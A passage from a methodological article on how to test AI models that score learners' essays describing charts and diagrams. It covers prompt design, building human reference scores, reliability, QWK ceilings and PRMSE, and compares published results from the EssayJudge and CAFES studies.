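The number of traits matters less than whether they suit the task. Favero and colleagues chose their essays partly because the traits cover several parts of what argumentation theorists consider a good argument, while most sets of student essays concentrate on language and rhetoric. The ASAP++ traits for essays based on a reading passage may be the better model for chart descriptions, because both tasks require students to use material supplied with the question. EssayJudge has no direct equivalent of prompt adherence, meaning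 how well an essay keeps to the question. Shengjie Li and Vincent Ng's *ICLE++* (2024), another ten-trait scheme for learners' essays, includes it along with a trait for the clarity of the thesis.

EssayJudge's persuasiveness rubric also combines whether an essay covers the important information, analyzes it correctly and reasons soundly, though a chart description can do some of these and not others. A separate trait for factual accuracy against the image would show more directly whether a grader can read the chart.

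### Traits that a program can score

Scoring essay length barely requires an AI model, because the top two levels of EssayJudge's rubric depend mostly on a word count. A 5 requires at least 150 words, and a 4 allows a shortfall of up to about 10 words. Ordinary code can count the words exactly, but language models often can't because they process text in chunks that don't always match whole words. Su and colleagues say the commercial models often hallucinate word counts, and these models did poorly on this trait. Apart from GPT-4o, their QWKs ranged from 0.25 to 0.46.

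A word count alone can't always determine the score. The rubric also covers whether the content is "substantial", and for scores below 4 it gives phrases such as "far below the requirement" instead of numbers. A programmer would have to choose the lower cut-offs, ideally by checking them against human-scored essays. A compromise is to count the words in code and include the total in the request, so that the model only has to judge the content.

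Even a perfect count might not agree perfectly with the human reference. EssayJudge's two experts differed by more than one point on essay length for 134 of the 1,054 essays, more than on any other trait except argument clarity. They may have estimated the length by eye, or disagreed about what counts as too long.

Length is also a useful baseline for the other traits, because a grader that can't beat it hasn't yet shown that it can judge writing. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, tested four small open models on 1,199 text-only ASAP essays. They also scored each essay by length alone, scaling the range of lengths for each question to the range of possible scores. The length-based scores had an average QWK of 0.523 with the human overall scores, while the best model reached 0.388.

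The baseline will be weaker for some essays and traits. Kucia and colleagues found that essay length correlated at 0.71 with human overall scores in a newer ASAP collection, but at only 0.18 with human scores in ELLIPSE, a set of learners' essays scored on six traits.

Other traits can be partly measured by counting. A program can check spelling or calculate the share of an essay's words that are distinct. But these measures are what Page called proxes, measurable stand-ins for the trait itself, and they can mislead because a student can use many different words but misuse half of them.

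### What the request contains

For every other trait, the researcher has to write a request to the model. Su and colleagues' request contains the image, question, essay and rubric, and gives the model the role of a professional English educator. It also tells the model twice to reply with only the score, because some models, especially the open ones, tended to add other text. The request includes the image even for traits like punctuation, which seems a sensible default because GPT-4o's QWK fell on all ten traits when Su and colleagues removed it.

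Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same request for the same essays, but give the model the role of an IELTS examiner. The role should resemble the people who gave the human reference scores, and researchers sometimes get this wrong. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that, under the guidelines for some ASAP essays, the raters should not be teachers, although other studies tell the model to act as one.

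Neither EssayJudge request describes the writer. Kucia and colleagues didn't describe the writer either, and suggest this may explain why their models were so strict on grammar, since a model that doesn't know a writer's age or first language may default to the standard of an idealised native speaker. Favero and colleagues told their models that the students were 13 years old, defined the trait, and gave an example essay for each score level. With the small models they tested, giving more than one example per level often led to malformed replies and much worse scores.

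Many EssayJudge reference scores end in a half, but the request gives "5" as its example of a reply. A grader that uses only whole numbers cannot match a 3.5 exactly. One solution is to ask for half points, as Kucia and colleagues do.

Huynh and colleagues instead use the probability that the model assigns to each possible score. If those probabilities are $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$ for the scores $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the final score is

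$$r = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

If a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a 3, the probability-weighted score is 3.6. This method only works with models whose probabilities are available.

### One trait per call or several

A researcher can send one request for each trait or ask for all the scores at once. Separate requests cost more, because each one must include the essay and, in image-based grading, the picture. Nguyen and colleagues used an average of 3.5 trait requests per essay, which took 3.4 to 6.4 times as long as a single request for an overall score. In their template, they tell the model to score "ONLY" the named trait and ignore all other aspects of the essay.

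The usual argument for scoring each trait in a separate request is that a model that has just given a low score for ideas may be more likely to give a low score for word choice. Huynh and colleagues tested how separate requests affect agreement, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 13 question-trait combinations from three ASAP questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters rank pairs of essays, so their results don't measure severity.

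Separate requests produced scores that agreed better with the human scores in 20 of the 26 comparisons, significantly so in 17. A single request was significantly better in four, all with GPT-4o. But the differences were small, with the largest being 0.057, for Llama on the language trait of question 4.

They also tried separate requests with extra context and three example essays, one high-scoring, one medium and one low. This gave GPT-4o its best result on all 13 combinations. On word choice, for example, its tau rose from 0.45 to 0.55. For Llama, the additions significantly lowered agreement on three traits. Examples are worth trying, but a researcher should check their effect on each model separately.

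For essays with images, I would start with a separate request for each trait, mainly because errors are then easier to trace. However, no test of this kind has used essays with images. The cost is often manageable. Scoring ten traits for all the EssayJudge essays takes 10,540 requests.

### A bare number or a reasoned answer

EssayJudge prompts the model for only a number, which is short and easy for a script to read. Favero and colleagues ask for a justification, then the score, then the model's confidence in it. They found that asking for the justification and the confidence consistently improved the scoring. The order probably matters, because a justification that comes after the score can't influence it. The confidence figures were less useful by themselves, because most were between 0.8 and 1.0 and did little to separate doubtful scores from reliable ones.

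Many newer models can reason before they reply, and users can often set how much. Two 2026 studies of automated scoring suggest that the benefit of reasoning varies by model, though neither is specifically about essays with images.

*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports that more reasoning improved accuracy overall, but most models stopped improving at the higher settings. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's kappa rose from 0.713 with minimal reasoning to 0.782 at the medium setting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's stayed between 0.788 and 0.794 at every setting. Two small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, did better with no reasoning than with a little.

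In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), where the answers came from AI models, more reasoning changed the average score by at most 0.004 of full marks but made scores more repeatable. When one model regraded the same answer, the standard deviation of its scores fell from 0.080 of full marks at low reasoning effort to 0.038 at high effort. This should help QWK, since erratic scoring lowers it.

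### Short prompts and full rubrics

Kucia and colleagues found that showing a grader the full rubric often lowers agreement when there are several traits to score. They tested five open models on three sets of text-only essays. Their keyword prompt gives only the trait names and the scale, from 1.0 (poor) to 5.0 (excellent) in half points. Their guidelines prompt adds the full description of each score.

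| Essays | What the models scored | Models with higher QWK on keywords | Llama 3.1 70B, keywords | Llama 3.1 70B, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREsS | Three traits | 5 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 2 of 5, with one tie | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall quality | 0 of 5 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Keywords therefore have a clear advantage on DREsS, mixed results on ELLIPSE, and a disadvantage for overall scores. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five models, did better with keywords on eight of the nine traits, all except content in DREsS.

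Kucia and colleagues suggest that several long descriptions in one prompt compete and make the model score too strictly. Their figures support the part about strictness. In all 15 combinations of model and essay set, the prompt with the smaller average bias towards high or low scores had an equal or higher QWK. The guidelines made every model stricter on DREsS and less strict on ASAP 2.0.

The equivalent form of QWK gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference between prompts comes from severity. On cohesion, Llama 3.1 70B had a QWK of 0.57 with keywords and 0.41 with guidelines, but its scores averaged 0.12 points too low with keywords and 0.55 too low with guidelines. Setting the gap between the means to zero, and changing nothing else, gives a QWK of about 0.58 for both prompts. The same calculation nearly removes the difference on five of the other eight traits, but keywords keep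 an advantage of 0.06 to 0.09 on syntax, phraseology and grammar. These are estimates, because the published figures are averages over two parts of each essay set. The results suggest that anyone who plans to correct the grader's severity should compare prompts after the correction.

The finding may also depend on putting several rubrics in one prompt. According to the paper, the models scored each trait independently, but the prompt lists all the traits together. If the descriptions interfere with one another, the problem should be smaller when each request contains only one trait's rubric, as in EssayJudge. Full rubrics did help with overall scores, where there is only one description, which is consistent with this explanation.

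Other research on text-only essays also suggests that a longer rubric is not always better. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) compared a full rubric, a simplified rubric and no rubric on essays from the TOEFL English test. Three of the four models were about as accurate with the simplified rubric as with the full one, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse as the rubric became more detailed.

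A rubric's wording can matter more than its length. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), a model revises its own rubric over ten rounds, using ten essays in each. Even when the starting rubric was a single sentence asking for a rating from 1 to 6, the revised version could outperform a carefully written human rubric. The revised rubrics added explicit if-then rules and a summary table. Refinement helped four of five models on the ASAP essays but only two on the TOEFL essays.

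Anyone who tries several prompts should choose among them on one set of essays and report QWK on another. Otherwise the chosen prompt's QWK will tend to be too high, because it partly reflects luck with the essays used to choose it.

Keyword prompts are riskier when essays describe images. EssayJudge's rubric for argument clarity depends heavily on whether the first paragraph introduces the topic of the image, which the trait's name doesn't suggest. A model given only the words "justifying persuasiveness" might reward a forceful style without checking the student's figures against the chart. For these two traits, a short rubric that mentions the image is a safer starting point than the name alone.

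## Building the human scores that the grader is compared with

Errors in the human reference lower a grader's QWK just as the grader's own errors do. Whoever builds the reference therefore has to keep those errors small and measure the ones that remain. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Recruit raters and train them on the rubric, using essays from outside the set.
2. Have at least two raters score every essay on every trait without seeing each other's scores.
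3. Save these first-round scores and calculate the agreement on each trait.
4. Settle the larger disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Publish the first-round scores along with the settled ones.

The steps are the same with or without images. EssayJudge is the main example with images, and most of the other evidence in this section comes from text-only essays.

### Recruiting and training raters

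More than 30 undergraduates applied to score the essays in *ICLE++*. A writing instructor explained the ten traits and the rubrics and demonstrated scoring on selected essays. The applicants then scored sample essays from outside the collection, and the researchers hired the six whose scores best matched the expected ones. Such a trial filters out careless raters, but also careful ones who read the rubric differently from the instructor, so some of the later agreement comes from the selection.

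*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Massachusetts trains the raters for its state tests. The raters review sample responses at each score level, discuss borderline cases, and must meet a qualification standard before they score real students' work.

For EssayJudge, Su and colleagues recruited two experts in English education, who each scored all ten traits of every essay. This is efficient, but an expert who likes an essay may score it generously on everything, so the human scores can contain halo too.

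### Scoring conditions

The way scoring is set up can affect how well human raters agree. In *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (2025), two human raters had a QWK of 0.54 on evidence and elaboration but only 0.34 on purpose and organisation. The raters said the work was harder because answers to several questions were mixed together and the scoring software couldn't show the question next to the answer. The study recommends letting raters finish one question before they start the next.

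Scoring all the essays on one prompt together probably matters more when the essays are about images. A rater can study the diagram of an Australian town's rainwater system once and then check all 23 essays about it. If the essays come in random order, the rater has to work out the diagram again each time. The image should also stay on the screen beside the essay, or raters will judge the essay's description of it from memory.

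### Settling disagreements

When the two EssayJudge experts' scores for a trait differed by one point or less, Su and colleagues averaged them. When the scores differed by more, three senior annotators reviewed the essay, discussed the trait and agreed on a final score. This happened for 548 of the 10,540 trait scores. Nearly three quarters of those cases involved three traits: argument clarity (154), essay length (134) and punctuation accuracy (118).

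Averaging the raters' scores is quick and cancels some of each rater's random error. Discussion takes longer, so it makes sense to save it for large gaps between scores. The people who settle the disagreements should not see the AI grader's score, because seeing it could bias the reference scores towards the AI's and raise the grader's QWK.

Another approach is to drop the disputed essays. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, collected 951 essays by Chinese primary school pupils, which two experts scored overall and on 34 detailed traits. For their test set, they kept only essays that both experts gave the same overall score. They did this to reduce errors in the reference scores, but it probably also makes the task easier, because essays that divide experts tend to be harder to score. A grader's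 QWK is therefore likely to be higher on such a set than on ordinary essays.

### Reporting agreement for each trait

Su and colleagues published how often the two experts' first-round scores were within one point of each other. They also had four postgraduates with excellent English each score about a quarter of the 1,054 essays, without discussing them with one another. They report the postgraduates' QWK with the finished reference scores as human performance.

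| Trait | Experts within one point | Postgraduates' QWK with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical diversity | 99.1% | 0.56 |
| Lexical diversity | 99.1% | 0.91 |
| Coherence | 98.5% | 0.89 |
| Justifying persuasiveness | 98.2% | 0.86 |
| Lexical accuracy | 98.1% | 0.91 |
| Grammatical accuracy | 97.2% | 0.93 |
| Organisational structure | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Punctuation accuracy | 88.8% | 0.86 |
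| Essay length | 87.3% | 0.77 |
| Argument clarity | 85.4% | 0.72 |
| All traits | 94.8% | 0.83 (average) |

Grammatical diversity ties for the highest agreement between the experts but has by far the lowest QWK for the postgraduates, although the two columns compare different people.

Su and colleagues take the 94.8% as evidence that the experts scored very consistently. That figure isn't enough on its own, because even raters who ignored the essays could be within one point of each other nearly every time.

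### How 99% adjacent agreement can go with a low QWK

Bunched scores lower QWK but not adjacent agreement. Suppose two raters score 100 essays on a trait where nearly everyone writes at a similar level:

| | Rater B: 2 | Rater B: 3 | Rater B: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: 2 | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Rater A: 3 | 11 | 28 | 11 |
| Rater A: 4 | 0 | 11 | 14 |

The raters never differ by more than a point, so their adjacent agreement is 100%. They differ by one point on 44 essays, which makes the average squared difference 0.44. Each rater's scores have a variance of 0.5, so the average squared difference over all possible pairs is 0.5 + 0.5, or 1. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.44/1, or 0.56. If the scores had been spread evenly from 1 to 5, with a variance of 2, the same differences would have given a QWK of 0.89.

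The two experts in Yang and colleagues' study were within one point of each other on 97.4% of the overall scores, but their QWK was 0.57. The overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.74. On the 34 detailed traits, the experts were within one point 90% of the time on average, and their average QWK was 0.41.

Human scores vary more on some traits than on others. ICLE++ uses a scale from 1 to 4 in half points, and 88% of its vocabulary scores lie between 2.5 and 3.5, compared with 53% of its prompt adherence scores. The variance is about 0.21 for vocabulary and 0.37 for prompt adherence, so errors of the same size reduce QWK nearly 1.8 times as much for vocabulary.

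Bunched scores could plausibly explain the 0.56 on grammatical diversity, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. The postgraduates may also have been stricter than the experts, or may have had a different idea of how varied a learner's sentences should be. The experts' first-round QWK, with the mean and standard deviation of each expert's scores, would help distinguish these explanations. Anyone who builds a human reference should report those figures for every trait.

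### Reliability

Classical test theory, a standard framework in educational measurement, treats each human score as a true score plus an error:

$$X = T + \varepsilon$$

The true score, $T$, is defined only as the average score that the essay would get from the whole population of suitable raters. The error, $\varepsilon$, is the difference between one rater's score and that average, whatever the cause, such as tiredness or a misread sentence. The theory assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score and to other raters' errors.

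Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between essays:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

If two raters have the same mean and the same amount of error, their QWK with each other equals $\rho_1$. Averaging their scores halves the error variance, so the average has a higher reliability:

$$\rho_Y = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/2} = \frac{2\rho_1}{1+\rho_1}$$

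### An example with reliability 0.70

Suppose that one rater's scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.70 is true variance and 0.30 is error. All raters have the same mean, and nobody rounds. The average of two raters then has a variance of 0.70 + 0.15, or 0.85. Because the errors are unrelated, the covariance is 0.70 in every comparison, and the equivalent form of QWK gives these results:

| Comparison | Calculation | QWK |
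|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 1.4 / (1 + 1) | 0.70 |
| Error-free grader with one rater | 1.4 / (0.70 + 1) | 0.82 |
| Error-free grader with the average of two raters | 1.4 / (0.70 + 0.85) | 0.90 |
| A further human of equal quality with that average | 1.4 / (1 + 0.85) | 0.76 |

A grader that gives every essay its exact true score can't reach a kappa of 1, because the reference contains errors that the grader doesn't share. But it scores well above 0.70, so the agreement between two raters is not an upper limit. The last row is the fairest target for a grader that would replace one human rater, because it compares a third person's scores with the same reference.

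### Uto's two ceilings

Researchers often treat the QWK between two human raters as the ceiling for a grader's QWK. *MADRAG* (2026), for example, reports it for each trait as an "approximate reference ceiling". *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that this ceiling is generally too low and derives two replacements that can be estimated from essays with two human scores each.

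The theoretical ceiling is the highest QWK that an error-free grader could reach against the average of two raters:

$$\kappa_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\rho_Y}$$

The human-like ceiling is the QWK with that average for a grader whose errors are as large as one human rater's:

$$\kappa_{\text{HL}} \approx \sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_Y}$$

With $\rho_1$ = 0.70, $\rho_Y$ is 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. The formulas give ceilings of 0.91 and 0.76, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 in the example. The first ceilings differ slightly because Uto assumes that the grader's scores have the same spread as the reference scores. True scores vary less than averages that contain errors, so an error-free grader would have to stretch its scores away from the mean by about 10% to reach 0.91, which would make them slightly less accurate.

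Uto tested the theory on simulated scores. With the noisiest raters, the QWK between two raters was only 0.48, and the estimated theoretical ceiling was 0.81. The simulated true scores reached a QWK of 0.80 against the average of the two raters' scores.

The gap is also large on real essays by English learners. In ELLIPSE, whose organisers randomly assigned two raters from a pool of 26 to each essay, Uto estimated these values:

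| Trait | QWK between two raters | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Syntax | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Vocabulary | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Phraseology | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Grammar | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Conventions | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

A fairly ordinary grader, trained on ELLIPSE essays, had an average QWK of 0.54 over the six traits. That is above the agreement between two raters, below the human-like ceiling and far below the theoretical ceiling. On the ASAP essays, which are less noisy, rater agreement and the two ceilings are closer together, averaging 0.75, 0.81 and 0.93 respectively.

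The formulas also give rough estimates of rater reliability and the theoretical ceiling for EssayJudge, if we assume that the postgraduates were as accurate as the experts and that their QWK with the reference is therefore the human-like ceiling. For grammatical diversity, a QWK of 0.56 implies a reliability of about 0.48 for one rater and a theoretical ceiling of about 0.81. For grammatical accuracy, 0.93 implies a reliability of about 0.91 and a ceiling of about 0.98. The 0.91 is much higher than the 0.52 between trained raters on grammar in ELLIPSE. The EssayJudge writers may have varied more in ability, but the figure deserves some caution until another group of raters reproduces it.

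These estimates depend on the theory's assumptions, and EssayJudge fits several of them poorly. Its reference scores are mostly averages, but the 548 disputed ones were settled by consensus. The same two experts scored every essay, so any habit they share, such as harshness towards missing articles, remains in the reference after averaging. Uto warns that this kind of shared bias may make the real ceiling lower than the formulas suggest.

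### PRMSE

Ceilings show how high a QWK could go. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) instead estimates directly how well a grader predicts the true scores:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the grader's scores and the true scores}}{\text{variance of the true scores}}$$

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction. A grader that gives every essay the average true score gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. Nobody can observe a true score, but the disagreement between two raters shows how much error the human scores contain. When every essay has two human scores, the calculation is:

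1. Take half the average squared difference between the two raters. This estimates one rater's error variance.
2. Halve it again to get the error variance of their average.
3. Subtract that from the average squared difference between the grader and the raters' average. The result estimates the grader's squared error against the true scores.
4. Subtract it also from the variance of the raters' average, to estimate the variance of the true scores.
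5. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 4, and subtract from 1.

In the example with reliability 0.70, the two raters' mean squared difference is 0.60, so the error variance is 0.30 for one rater and 0.15 for their average. The mean squared difference between the additional human rater's scores and that average is 0.45. Subtracting the average's error variance of 0.15 leaves 0.30. The true variance is the variance of the averaged scores minus the same error variance, 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.30/0.70 = 0.57. The additional rater's QWK was 0.76, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

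PRMSE is most useful for comparing graders tested on different essays. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (2020), Loukina, Madnani and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores and groups of human raters of different quality. They compared one fixed set of machine scores with pairs of these raters. The machine's average correlation with the pair's average score was 0.69 when the raters were poor and 0.86 when they were good, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. Subtracting the machine's agreement from the human raters' agreement, a common adjustment, didn't remove the effect of rater quality.

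The method needs the right data:

- The essays with two scores must be a random sample of all the essays. Double-scoring only the difficult ones would exaggerate the raters' error.
- Several raters should score different sets of essays, so that one person's habits don't affect the whole reference. Their scores should have similar means and variances.
- Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-scored responses, or about 500 if the raters' correlation is above 0.65. The number matters, not the percentage of the whole set.

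Two experts scored all 1,054 essays in EssayJudge, which is enough essays to calculate PRMSE, but the calculation needs their separate first-round scores. Because EssayJudge has only one pair of raters, PRMSE would also count their shared scoring habits as part of the true score.

Small samples can give very unstable results. With 100 double-scored responses, the simulated estimates for one machine spanned a range of 0.12 with the best raters and about 1 with the worst. Tian and colleagues compared four language models on Massachusetts English responses, with 110 to 128 responses per model, so the difference in reading comprehension between Claude Sonnet 4 (PRMSE 0.94) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.83) could easily be due to chance. The gap in written expression between Sonnet 4 (0.67) and GPT-5 (0.23) is more convincing.

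There is no settled standard for a good PRMSE. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.70 in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. They artificially worsened a program's scores on a picture-description question in an English test and found that students' test results changed notably when PRMSE fell below 0.70. This minimum is demanding, since the human rater in the example has a PRMSE of 0.57.

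Casabianca and colleagues also mention a question with a QWK of 0.86 and a PRMSE of only 0.25, and they present this as a conflict between the measures. If the grader and the human raters had similar means and spreads, a QWK of 0.86 would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.72. The two figures may therefore come from different sets of essays, since researchers usually estimate rater error from a smaller double-scored sample.

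### When raters legitimately differ

Raters sometimes disagree because they have different opinions, but reliability, ceilings and PRMSE all treat disagreement as error. Suppose a student describes how a factory makes carbonated drinks. One expert gives a 4 for argument clarity because the first paragraph introduces the diagram clearly, and the other gives a 2 because a description of a factory has no central argument. The rubric supports both readings. If the senior annotators settle on 4, the reference score is the same as if both experts had given a 4, and a grader that gives a 2 is counted as two points off even though it agrees with one of them.

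Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that researchers should combine raters' judgments only if two conditions hold: each item has one correct answer, and a mistake does the same harm on an obvious case as on a borderline one. Otherwise, they recommend comparing the machine with one rater at a time and averaging the results. Even when both conditions hold, they find no theoretically justified way to substitute human judgments for the correct answers. Essay scoring often fails both conditions. A persuasive essay may have no single correct score, and giving a 2 to an essay that every rater would give a 5 is worse than misjudging one on which they disagree.

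They also propose a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest panel of human raters whose combined judgment beats the machine's. In the example with reliability 0.70, the average of two raters has a QWK of 0.76 with a rater outside the panel, and the average of three has 0.78. A grader with an average QWK of 0.77 against individual raters would therefore have a rater equivalence of three, which is easier to explain to a school than a QWK.

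When individual scores are used, a tired rater's mistake counts as much as a considered opinion. Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, proposes studying where disagreements come from and training graders on individual raters' scores. To help separate mistakes from real differences of opinion, each expert can rescore a sample of essays some weeks later. If the same expert again gives low argument clarity scores to descriptions without a stated argument, the experts disagree about the rubric. If the large gaps between experts appear on different essays the second time, they are mostly error. In EssayJudge, the 154 essays with large gaps on argument clarity would be the best place to start.

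## What tests found, trait by trait

Most published QWK values for graders that read images come from three tests on the EssayJudge essays, dated February 2025, May 2025 and March 2026. Commercial models that scored these essays without any correction usually had a QWK between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the trait. GPT-4o did far better in the earliest test, but neither later test supports that result. A September 2026 study of handwritten exam answers adds evidence from a different task.

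### Eighteen models from 2024

Su and colleagues tested eight commercial models and ten small open models that anyone can download and run. The models received the image and the rubric but no example essays. The table gives the QWK with the human reference for the three best commercial models, the best open model (InternVL2) and the four postgraduates who served as the human comparison.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | InternVL2 | Human raters |
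|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical accuracy | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Grammatical accuracy | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Grammatical diversity | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Punctuation accuracy | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Coherence | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Organisational structure | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
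| Justifying persuasiveness | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Essay length | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Argument clarity | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

The other five commercial models averaged between 0.40 and 0.48. For each of the eight, the weakest trait was either argument clarity or essay length. Lexical accuracy was the strongest trait, or tied for strongest, for six of them.

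GPT-4o led on every trait except argument clarity, where it came sixth of the eight commercial models. Its squared error on that trait was 70% of what chance would produce, compared with 11% on lexical accuracy. All eight models had a QWK between 0.26 and 0.35 on argument clarity. With 1,054 essays, a value of 0.33 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.38, so the order of the models on this trait means little, but all of them scored far below the postgraduates, who reached 0.72.

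The division between lower-order and higher-order traits predicts these results only loosely. Vocabulary and grammar were among the traits with higher agreement, but punctuation, also a lower-order trait, averaged 0.44 over the eight commercial models, below justifying persuasiveness (0.50) and organisational structure (0.49).

The ten open models, which had 6 to 11 billion parameters, averaged only 0.17 over all traits, against 0.50 for the commercial ones. In the published version of the paper, Su and colleagues added a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, which averaged 0.47, compared with 0.16 for the 7-billion-parameter version. They write that it still falls short of most commercial models, but its average is higher than those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Step-1V, and practically the same as Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Much of the gap between open and commercial models is therefore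 probably due to size. The larger Qwen2-VL was also weakest on argument clarity, at 0.34.

### The same models in a second test

In *CAFES*, Su, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a method in which GPT-4o reviews another model's scores. To measure the benefit, they recorded the scores of 11 models before any review. These scores, from May 2025, are a second measurement on the EssayJudge essays. Two of the commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 and GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, are the same versions as in the first measurement.

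| Trait | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EssayJudge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAFES | GPT-4o-mini, EssayJudge | GPT-4o-mini, CAFES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical accuracy | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Grammatical accuracy | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Grammatical diversity | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Punctuation accuracy | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Coherence | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
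| Organisational structure | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Justifying persuasiveness | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Essay length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Argument clarity | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

For both models, the EssayJudge and CAFES results for a trait differ by about 0.10 on average. CAFES reports the lower value in 14 of the 20 comparisons. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, organisational structure had the third-lowest QWK of any trait in EssayJudge (0.39) and the highest in CAFES (0.57).

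The choice of essays can't explain this, because both tests used the same 1,054. Random variation in the models' replies is also unlikely to explain it, since it should largely average out over so many essays. But EssayJudge used a separate request for each trait, whereas CAFES asked an "English writing examiner" for all ten scores in a single request, plus a confidence level from 1 to 10 for each. The two tests may also have rounded the half-point reference scores differently.

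Most of these differences point the same way as the small advantage Huynh and colleagues found for separate requests on text-only essays, but the setups of the two multimodal tests differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. A model's published QWK can easily be off by 0.10 for someone who writes a different request, so a lead of 0.03 over another model in someone else's table is a poor reason to choose a grader.

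Lexical and grammatical diversity look much weaker in CAFES than in EssayJudge. GPT-4o-mini had 0.34 and 0.38 on them, against 0.64 on grammatical accuracy. Several other models in CAFES had a similar gap:

| Model, unaided, in CAFES | Lexical accuracy | Lexical diversity | Grammatical accuracy | Grammatical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| InternVL2.5 (26 billion parameters) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
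| Llama 3.2 Vision (90 billion) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no such gap, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was weak on all four traits. In EssayJudge, the eight commercial models averaged 0.55 and 0.52 on the diversity traits, slightly below their 0.61 and 0.59 on the accuracy traits. Weakness on diversity may therefore depend on both the request and the model.

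Essay length is the most consistent problem. In CAFES, it had the lowest agreement of any trait for all three commercial models, with a QWK of 0.23 to 0.27. Argument clarity was again below average for each model, but at 0.31 to 0.41 it did not stand out as it had in EssayJudge.

### GPT-4o's unconfirmed result

GPT-4o averaged 0.74 in EssayJudge, 0.22 higher than the next model. On lexical accuracy, lexical diversity and coherence, it came within 0.02 of the postgraduates. There are several reasons to doubt this result, but if it holds, GPT-4o could stand in for a human rater on several traits without correction.

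CAFES provides an indirect check on GPT-4o's results in EssayJudge. GPT-4o reviewed another model's scores using each essay and its image, the rubrics and the notes it had written on the essay's strengths, and it could change any score that looked wrong. A model with a QWK of 0.89 on lexical accuracy should have raised the final QWKs well above those of the weaker models, but the highest final QWK for any model on any trait was 0.59. The highest QWK before review, GPT-4o-mini's 0.64 on grammatical accuracy, fell to 0.57 afterward, although GPT-4o's own QWK on that trait in EssayJudge was 0.85.

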